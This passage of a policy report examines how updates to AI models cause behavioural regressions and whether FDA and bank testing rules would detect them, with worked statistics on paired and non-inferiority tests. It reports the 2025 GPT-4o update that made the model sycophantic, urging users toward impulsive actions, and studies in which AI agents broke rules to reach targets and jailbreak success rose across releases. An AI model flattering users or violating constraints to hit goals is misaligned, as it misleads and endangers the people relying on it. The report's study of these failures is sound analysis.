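The bank can therefore switch models on the last day of the notice period without testing the new one, and the switch itself breaks no rule. But an untested model may cause legal breaches that a test would have revealed. That risk is a good reason to test, though a bank in a hurry may prefer to rely on its employees to catch mistakes.

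### Whether to wait for rules

The main argument for waiting to write rules is that generative AI is changing too fast for any fixed framework to keep up. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the agencies left it out for this reason. For example, a rule could require banks to set a model's temperature to zero for consistent answers, but vendors could then remove the setting, as some have done. The article also argues that banks' existing duties still apply, and treats the footnote as a challenge to adapt without waiting for rules.

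Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. This is a good reason to start examining banks' AI now, but the tools have become weaker. Examiners can ask how a bank tested its new model, but they have less power than they had a year ago to insist on a better test.

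State attorneys general have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and want it to act, moving in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks have to work out the answers alone. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage is so high partly because there could have been few such lawsuits in 2021, before most companies used the technology. Still, if regulators set no standard for testing an update, a court may have to decide after the event whether a bank did enough.

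The argument about speed is much stronger against detailed technical rules than against basic change control. A requirement to give notice, let the customer try the new model and allow time for tests doesn't depend on how the model works, and it becomes more useful as models change more often. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, already has a similar contract clause for AI, which combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, after industry objected to an earlier draft (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure, but warns them not to assume that they have the GSA's bargaining power.

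Bargaining power is also the best argument for a common rule on notice. A community bank that buys a finished complaint-handling product may never speak to the company that made the model. If regulators expected every bank to have notice and a test period, vendors would have a reason to offer both as standard. Vendors would then have to run old models for longer, and would probably pass some of the expense on to banks. The GSA clause is too new to show how large that expense would be.

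## What has gone wrong when AI models were updated?

The best-known evidence that an update can make a model worse comes from 2023, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the models behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of both models the same eight tasks. GPT-4's results moved in both directions:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
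|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Answers US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Gives an answer to opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions that it should refuse | 21% | 5% |
| Answers multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

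GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same three months.

GPT-4's medical score fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of its answers went from right to wrong, and up to 4% went from wrong to right.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", and neither did the calculation. They also noted that the code test penalised the June version for adding text around its code, even when the code was correct.

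Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March version's programs were correct, compared with 70% of the June version's. The objection about primes is only partly right. The figures in the table come from a later version of the paper, which used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell. The two tests probably disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor chose non-primes with no small factors, whereas many of the non-primes in the later version were even numbers, which are easy to spot. The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version did, and its replies averaged 638 characters. The June version skipped the reasoning, and its replies averaged four characters.

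The distinction matters less to a deployer, because extra text around a correct label could still stop the bank's case-management software from reading it. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about products built on these models. In July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved, Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

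### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal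 probably made the model even more sycophantic.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched the update.

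By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good.

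According to *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, the sycophantic version never reached the API, which deployers' software uses to call a model. A manufacturer using a pinned version would have been unaffected. But a similar fault in a future pinned version could harm patients using the triage assistant. If a patient wrote that their chest pain was probably just heartburn, a sycophantic model might agree and ask fewer questions.

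### Faults that appeared without a new model

Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025, although the company had not intended to change them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | From 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
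| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Some customers were affected more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

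The compiler bug surfaced when Anthropic tried to fix a similar fault, for which it had added a workaround in December 2024. The following August, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, and without it the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Customers who used the same models through a cloud company were much less exposed. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The corrupted output and the compiler bug did not affect either service. A deployer that tested Sonnet 4 through Bedrock would therefore have learned little about how it was performing on Anthropic's own service.

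Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first found it hard to tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers that it had identified the causes, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). At first, a bank that sent 200 test complaints a day to Sonnet 4 would have had only one or two misrouted each day.

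In spring 2026, a comparable incident affected Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and chose odd tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew four days later.

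Code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to be brief, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for two models. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a deployer whose software called the models directly would have avoided these problems. But one of the two related products was the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own AI agents, so the problems could have reached products built with it. The incident shows that changes to instructions and surrounding software can noticeably degrade a product even when the model's weights stay the same.

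### What happens on medical tasks

Newer versions have mostly done as well as older ones or better on medical exam questions. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, gave 600 questions from China's medical licensing exam to successive versions of two chatbots. DeepSeek's score went from 92.0% with R1 to 91.0% with V3.2, and ChatGPT's from 87.2% with GPT-4o to 89.3% with GPT-5.2. Neither difference was statistically significant. Two senior doctors rated the wrong answers, and the share that could endanger a patient did not change significantly either.

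Wang and colleagues did not count negative flips, the questions that went from right to wrong. DeepSeek's total of wrong answers rose from 48 to 54, so it could have had anywhere from 6 to 54 negative flips.

In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) put 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam to the ChatGPT option labelled "GPT-4" in June 2023 and again in December 2024. With the answer choices shown, its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7%. The reported p-value of 0.027 fits only one pair of totals, in which 16 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, a negative flip rate of 3.0%. The paper's statistics should be treated with some caution, because it also reports a p-value of 1.00 for a rise from 68.1% to 81.7% on questions without answer choices, which is impossible for a paired test with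 those scores.

Smaller studies found more mixed results. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* tested ChatGPT-4 three times over 180 days. The model answered 47 of 51 yes-or-no questions correctly at the start, 46 after 15 days and 50 at the end. Its score on multiple-choice questions peaked on day 15, then fell below its starting level. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, three chatbots answered the same 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some new answers followed medical guidelines more closely and others less closely. With samples this small, ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the change.

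The warnings in AI models' medical answers have changed far more than the models' exam scores. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the trend partly reflects which models were available each year.

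The comparison within GPT-4o is cleaner. When Sharma and colleagues asked it to explain mammograms, the May 2024 release included a disclaimer in 11.7% of answers, the August release in 1.7% and the November release in none. A deployer that moved from one release to the next would have lost the warning without changing its own software. This may matter less than it seems, because a suggestion to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, and a manufacturer can print its own warning on the screen and should not depend on the model to supply one.

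Medical researchers can miss changes between releases of a model if they treat all releases with the same name as one model. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticised a review of mental health studies for not accounting for the several releases named "GPT-4".

### Financial tasks and general behaviour

The evidence on finance is thinner, and no study of financial tasks seems to have counted negative flips. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that models' stock-picking signals improved over successive updates, but the later versions were also tested under different market conditions. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that a newer model may score higher on financial questions while changing what it refuses, how it cites sources or how reliably it uses tools. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

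A bank also needs to know how consistent the old version was. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran financial tasks 16 times under each set of conditions. With temperature at zero, two small models gave identical answers every time, but a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, was only 12.5% consistent. A bank would learn very little about an update by comparing one answer from such a model before and after it.

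Studies of general questions handle this variation better. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 percentage points, with reliably better results on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse results on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points and results got worse on 12.7% of questions, although chance could explain that many losses. Llama's losses were concentrated in physics and Qwen's in law. A bank would care more about the losses in law.

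Updates can also change how strict a model is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version changes tested made models grade essays more harshly or more leniently. Accuracy rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT-5 found more faults in software specifications than GPT-4o did, but the typical false alarm rate rose from 15% to 24%. A triage assistant also grades severity, so a similar change in strictness could affect who gets sent to emergency care.

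Safety does not improve with every version either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether AI agents broke rules to reach a target, using the same 40 scenarios for nine pairs of older and newer models. Violations fell in five pairs and rose in four, with the clearest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9). *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded across eight releases. The rate rose for GPT and Claude and fell for Pixtral and Qwen. Within GPT, attacks that included images became more successful and text-only attacks slightly less so, a difference that an overall safety score could hide.

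None of these studies tested an authorised medical device or a bank's working system. The closest published case is Imvaria's update to Fibresolve, which produced negative flips for two of 300 patients, but Fibresolve reads lung scans and is not a chatbot. An update might do less harm to a finished product than to a bare model, because the product has filters and a professional checks its output. It might also do more harm, because each step in the product depends on the one before. There is too little published evidence to tell which is more common.

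### Why an update can make things worse

A vendor cannot easily retrain a model to change one habit, such as excessive caution, without affecting others, because the same weights produce all of them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by successive models, cites earlier research in which further training on harmless examples weakened a model's safety more on some topics than on others. Changes can also interact, as they did in GPT-4o. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of planned changes for this reason, but a manufacturer cannot do so if it knows nothing about the vendor's training methods.

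Prompts cause a different problem, because deployers fit them to one version of a model. An engineer tries several wordings on the current model and keeps the one that works best, which gives that model an advantage in any later comparison with its replacement. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used two prompts to have models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. For nearly every family of models, updates lost many more correct answers with one prompt than with the other. A poor fit can also make an old model look worse than it is. GPT-4 scored 1.2% on the Wikipedia task in March 2023 partly because it gave answers in a format that the search program could not read.

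Going back to the old version is only a partial remedy. With the better of those two prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct answers, but moving back lost 21.8% of the new model's. As a compromise, Sheng and Lu tried having software send only the riskiest tenth of requests to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. They found no warning sign that reliably identified the risky requests across different tasks and updates.

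Changes to filters, default settings and serving software can also make a model's output worse, even if the model itself stays the same. This explains how Claude could get worse in 2025 under an unchanged model name. Rewriting the prompt may not fix problems caused by these changes.

Some decline on individual cases is also to be expected, because if the old version always answered a question correctly, the new version can only match it or do worse. Performance therefore has the most room to fall on the tasks where staff have learned to trust the model most.

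### Types of regression

Behavioural regressions fall into roughly seven types. The last column gives hypothetical effects on the triage assistant (T) or the bank's complaint-handling assistant (B).

| Type | Documented example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4's score on medical licensing questions fell by 4.2 points in 2023 | T: more patients get the wrong urgency level |
| Subgroup | Qwen 3 improved overall but got worse at law | T: advice gets worse for older patients only |
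| Rare severe error | Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into a small share of English answers | T: it classes an occasional heart attack as routine |
| Refusal | GPT-4 went from answering 97.6% of opinion questions to 22.1% | T: it stops when a patient mentions an overdose |
| Tone or persuasion | GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025 | B: draft replies promise refunds to angry customers |
| Format | GPT-4 added text that stopped its code from running | B: the case-management software rejects a label |
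| Tool use | Claude Code chose odd tools after losing its earlier reasoning | B: it looks up the wrong customer's account |

One update can cause several of these problems at once. Format errors are among the easiest to find, because a program can check every output. Chishti and colleagues found several with only 25 prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in data nobody had asked for, while most of the database and login code stayed reliable.

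The evidence is weakest for subgroups and rare severe errors, which may matter most in medicine. The subgroup example in the table concerns exam subjects rather than groups of patients, and the Claude example was strange but mostly easy to notice. A model that wrongly reassures one patient in 5,000 would probably make no such error on a 600-question exam.

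## Would the required tests catch a behavioural regression?

The tests these rules require would probably catch an update that made a product much worse at its main task. They could easily miss an update that harmed a small group of patients or customers, or that introduced a rare but serious error. Part of this problem is statistical, and better rules would not remove that part.

### How an average can hide a loss

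Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of the triage assistant on 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 910. A case-by-case comparison shows that the new version got 40 cases wrong that the old one got right, and 50 right that the old one got wrong. Suppose also that 100 of the patients are over 80, and that 20 of the 40 new errors are among them.

| Patients | Cases | Old version right | Lost | Gained | New version right |
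|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 20 | 0 | 70 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 (90%) | 20 | 50 | 840 (93.3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 40 | 50 | 910 (91%) |

The result in the oldest patients is very unlikely to be due to chance. All 20 answers that changed got worse, which would happen about once in a million tests if gains and losses were equally likely. Anyone who split the results by age would see the problem, but the update would still pass a test with only an overall pass mark.

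### Proving that a new version is no worse

Running both versions on the same cases is called a paired comparison. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between them, so the uncertainty comes only from the cases that changed:

Difference = (gained − lost) / cases = (50 − 40) / 1,000 = +1.0 point

Standard error ≈ √(gained + lost) / cases = √90 / 1,000 = 0.95 points

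The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. If the manufacturer had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points.

A non-inferiority test sets a margin, the largest loss the manufacturer will accept. The new version passes only if the lower confidence limit on the difference is above the negative of that margin. With a 2-point margin, the update passes here because the one-sided 95% limit is 1.0 − 1.645 × 0.95, or about −0.6 points, which is above −2.

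A weaker rule would release the update unless the test found significant harm, so a small, imprecise test would make a bad update more likely to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a new version that is really 20 points worse, tested with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The weaker rule would release it 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

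They also simulated an update that improved 31 subgroups and harmed one, with 512 cases in each. The weaker rule released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. The loss exceeded the 2-point margin by only 0.2 points, so the 99.7% figure is less serious than it sounds. With a single subgroup, the weaker rule released the harmful update less often, in 92.7% of trials. Testers who check many subgroups usually demand stronger evidence before they call any one result significant, which makes harm easier to miss under the weaker rule.

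Proving non-inferiority takes a lot of cases. Suppose the versions are equally good overall and 9% of cases change one way or the other. The manufacturer uses a 2-point margin and a one-sided 5% test, and wants an 80% chance that such an update will pass:

Cases needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.09 / 0.02² ≈ 1,390

The first number in the brackets comes from the 5% test and the second from the 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call power.

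This calculation covers only one group. With 100 patients aged over 80, an equally good version would meet a 2-point margin only about one time in six. If the manufacturer tested ten subgroups with 1,390 cases each, an equally good version would pass all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To restore the overall chance to 80%, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 cases per subgroup, or 30,000 in total. Few manufacturers could collect that many, so most would have to test fewer groups or accept wider margins. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time, even when further training had raised average accuracy, because there was too little data to rule out harm.

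One non-inferiority test also gives little protection over a long series of updates. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied "bio-creep", a term from drug research for a gradual decline across successive approvals, by simulating manufacturers that kept proposing changes. One simple policy compared each update with the original device, and another compared it with the current version. Both required an update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one, yet performance regularly declined. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that proposes ten of them has a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

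In simulations, Feng and colleagues largely prevented this with policies that limit bad approvals over the whole series of updates while still approving most of the useful changes. The simulations assumed an unchanging patient population, which a real manufacturer can't count on. The FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the previous version limits how far performance can fall, but not how many bad updates pass by chance.

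### Rare errors

Suppose the new version tells one patient in 1,000 that a heart attack can wait for a routine appointment. A test of 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing no such error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 cases without a single error. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,740 cases.

Showing that an update has made a rare error more common is harder still. If the rate rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, and the two versions fail on different patients, the manufacturer would need to run about 18,500 cases through both to detect the increase with the same 5% test and 80% power.

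Testers can improve their chances of catching an error by choosing cases in which it is likely. A set of 500 unusual descriptions of heart attacks would probably expose a weakness sooner than 10,000 ordinary conversations. But the manufacturer couldn't use the result to estimate how often the error will happen in clinics, and the method would help only with errors that someone had thought of.

### When the test itself misleads

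These calculations assume that each version gives a fixed answer and that the tester knows whether it is right. Neither assumption is safe for generative products.

Random variation makes single runs unreliable for finding which cases changed. Cacioli checked single runs against ten repeated runs when comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change over the repeated runs. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that had reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability across a whole test set. Detecting a change in a single critical case takes many more. If the triage assistant used to handle one kind of stroke correctly 90% of the time and now does so 70% of the time, the manufacturer would need nearly 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of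 detecting the change. Adding runs takes only computing time, whereas adding cases also takes clinicians' time.

A developer can also pass a test by trying often enough. After a failed test, the triage assistant's manufacturer might rewrite the prompt 20 times and run each version on the same 1,200 cases. The best score will partly reflect luck. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the limit. When the tester could choose any candidate that passed, one got through in 97.5% of trials. Adjusting the test for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%.

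Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of luck misleads developers of conventional predictive models. Across five collections of data sets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better in testing were no better, or were worse, on data held back from the start. The share was 38% to 64% for apparent gains of half a percentage point or less, but at most 4% for gains above two points. Sunaryono proposes choosing an update on one part of the data, judging it on another, and accepting it only if the lower limit of its gain exceeds a set minimum. On 12 clinical tasks using past data, this cut the share of false improvements from 20% to zero. The method will reject some small but real improvements, and it has not been shown to work for language models.

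Leaked test cases can also hide a loss of accuracy. If 100 of the 1,000 triage cases had entered the new model's training data, it might answer all 100 correctly instead of 90. Those ten extra correct answers would cancel out ten new errors on the other 900 in the total score. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by keeping its test cases private and regularly adding new ones.

Automated graders also make errors. If a grading model misjudged 5% of answers at random, the share of cases that appeared to change in the earlier non-inferiority example would rise from 9% to about 17%, and the manufacturer would need about 2,600 cases instead of 1,390. More cases would not correct a consistent bias, such as scoring longer answers higher, so the manufacturer would have to compare a sample of the grader's decisions with those of clinicians.

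After release, the right answer may become known late or never. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developers judge it by whether a doctor diagnoses the disease within 30 months. A vendor may retire a foundation model within about a year of releasing it, so a product built on one could have changed models twice before the first patients' outcomes were complete. The software's output can also determine which outcomes are discovered. If the bank's assistant fails to flag a fraud complaint, the bank may never investigate it closely enough to find the mistake.

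### What each rule would catch

The table applies the two FDA approaches to the triage assistant and the two bank documents to the complaint-handling assistant. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so its column describes a bank that chooses to follow it anyway. None of the documents goes through these types of regression one by one, so the cells are judgements about what each document would probably lead a firm to do.

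| | FDA-authorised plan (PCCP) | FDA's re-benchmarking idea | SR 26-2 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new model trigger a test? | Yes, if the plan lists the change | Yes, and perhaps at regular intervals too | The bank decides | The bank decides; a material change may prompt a new risk assessment |
| Would the test measure: | | | | |
| Lower accuracy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, once outcomes arrive | Yes |
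| Harm to a subgroup? | Only for groups with their own pass mark | Only for groups with enough cases | Only if the bank splits the results | Only if the bank splits the results |
| A rare severe error? | Rarely | Rarely, though later reviews by clinicians could help | Rarely | Suggested for monitoring, with no set method |
| More refusals? | Only if the plan limits them | Only if the benchmark counts them | Unlikely | Only if the bank counts them |
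| A worse tone? | Unlikely | Possibly, through reviews by clinicians | Unlikely | Only if the bank checks it |
| Format errors? | Probably, in tests of the whole device | Probably, in tests of the whole device | Possibly | Only if the bank checks them |
| Misuse of tools? | Only if the test cases use them | Only if the test cases use them | Unlikely | Possibly, since it covers permitted data and actions |
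| Who sees a bad result? | The manufacturer; the FDA at an inspection | The manufacturer; the FDA before or after release, depending on the option it chooses | The bank; an examiner who asks | The bank; an examiner who asks |

SR 26-2 does poorly at catching behavioural regressions, partly because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote it for models that produce "quantitative estimates". Outcomes analysis can check a forecast of loan defaults against actual defaults, but no later outcome settles whether a letter to an upset customer had the right tone.

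A regression can get past these rules if no one runs a test, the test measures the wrong thing, or someone lacks information they need.

A trigger failure occurs when no one starts a test. The vendor may not announce a change, or the deployer may decide that an announced change is immaterial. Testing on a fixed schedule would help in both cases and is the best feature of the FDA's re-benchmarking idea. SR 26-2, by contrast, dropped the annual review.

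A failure of measurement occurs when a firm runs a test that cannot detect the regression. OpenAI knew that it was changing GPT-4o in April 2025 and tested the new version, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Many cells in the table begin with "only if", which suggests that this is the most common weakness in the rules. The FDA recognises part of the problem. According to Lenz, it has asked the public which outcomes manufacturers should measure and how many cases they need.

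Even a deployer that tests well can lack information about the model it is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine used dated or numbered version names, and seven published numerical safety results. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one the company had evaluated. For names that can be switched to a different release, only two companies had a central list of which release each name currently referred to. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing.

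One person did the scoring, using only public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. A large bank might learn more through its contract, but for most deployers, the findings mean that a vendor's published safety results are weak evidence about the model they are using on a given day. SR 26-2 also provides no way for banks to warn each other about problems they find in a shared model, such as a new version that misses fraud complaints.

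A deployer can test regularly and choose better tests on its own, which would fix most failures in when tests are run and what they measure. But it depends on the vendor for much of the information it needs.

### Better ways to test an update

The simplest method is a fixed regression suite, a set of cases the deployer runs on every new version. Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers first write down what the model must and must not do, then group their tests by type of risk and block any update that fails a required group. For the complaint-handling assistant, one group could check the format of category labels and another could contain only fraud complaints, so that a good average score could not make up for a failure on fraud.

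A deployer should not build the test suite only from cases the old version got right. Some of those answers were lucky, so even the old version would probably get a few wrong on a second run. The deployer can avoid blaming the new version for such chance errors by running both versions at the time of the update.

A flip limit sets a maximum negative flip rate. In the first example, the new version got 40 of the 900 cases wrong that the old one had got right, a rate of 4.4%, so a 2% limit would have blocked the update despite its better average. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier research that builds such a limit into training, partly by teaching the new model to imitate the old one. According to Cacioli, another group reduced negative flips by up to 40% with an adapter, an added component that makes a new model more compatible with its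 predecessor. These methods require access to the model's weights, so a deployer that rents a model would need the vendor to apply them. A limit of zero is unrealistic for a generative product because random variation alone causes some flips.

In shadow running, also called shadow deployment, the new version processes real requests alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its answers. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this to reduce the number of answers that people have to check. If two versions give the same answer, they must be equally right or wrong, so only their disagreements can make one version less accurate than the other:

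Fall in accuracy ≤ share of cases on which the versions disagree

Suppose both versions sort the bank's 20,000 monthly complaints and disagree on 120 of them, or 0.6%. Switching to the new version can then lower accuracy across the 20,000 by at most 0.6 percentage points. If the bank can tolerate a one-point fall, it can accept the new version without checking which answers are correct.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of acceptable updates needed no human checks. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, a typical update needed 327 checks, compared with 2,906 if people had checked cases at random. In the main experiment, the method raised an alarm for 98.6% of the tests in which accuracy had fallen by at least two points, and never for an update that was no worse.

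These results are strong, but the method only covers answers that a person can mark right or wrong, such as category labels, and not open-ended text like the bank's draft replies. The language models in the study were also small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. A low overall rate of disagreement can also hide harm to a subgroup. If 1,000 of the bank's complaints each month concern unauthorised payments, all 120 disagreements could be among them, which is 12% of that group. The bank should therefore apply the limit to each important group separately. When Balachandran did this with known regressions in particular groups, the method found 89% of them.

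Shadow running can also reveal problems that appear only with live requests. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to software for robots and similar agents. Shadow running found an average of 17 cases per run in which an update changed behaviour governed by the system's policies, and eight in which the software retried actions erratically, all of which tests in an isolated environment had missed. For a medical product, shadow running also means that no patient receives advice from the new version during the test.

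Staged release, or canary release, gives the new version to a small share of users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending it 5% to 10% of requests for 24 to 48 hours, and restoring the old version if results get worse. This should quickly expose format errors or a surge in refusals, but it is much less useful for detecting rare problems. If the bank sent 10% of its complaints to the new version for two days, that version would process about 133, of which about seven would concern unauthorised payments. Even if the new version missed 9% of such complaints and the old one only 3%, the new version would still catch all seven more than half the time. The bank would need about six weeks, most of a 60-day notice period, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

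*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that most research on staged release concerns ordinary software. With AI models, the mix of requests may change during the comparison and make a new version look better or worse than it is. A device manufacturer also can't use staged release to avoid FDA clearance, because even the first patients would be using the changed device.

Rollback, which means restoring the old version, limits the damage from a regression that the tests miss. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that retrains small language models. In one case the system added 17 training examples to correct two remaining errors, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it went back to the earlier version instead of trying to fix the new one. Rollback works only if the old version is still available. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds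 that a firm should restore the whole configuration, not only the model. If the triage assistant's manufacturer restored the old model but kept the prompt written for the new one, patients would be using a combination that nobody had tested.

None of these studies followed updates to a regulated product in normal use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, found that current evidence does not favour any particular trigger or schedule for updating models in clinics. It recommends checking performance on rare findings, subgroups and earlier tasks after each update.

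### Can people catch what tests miss?

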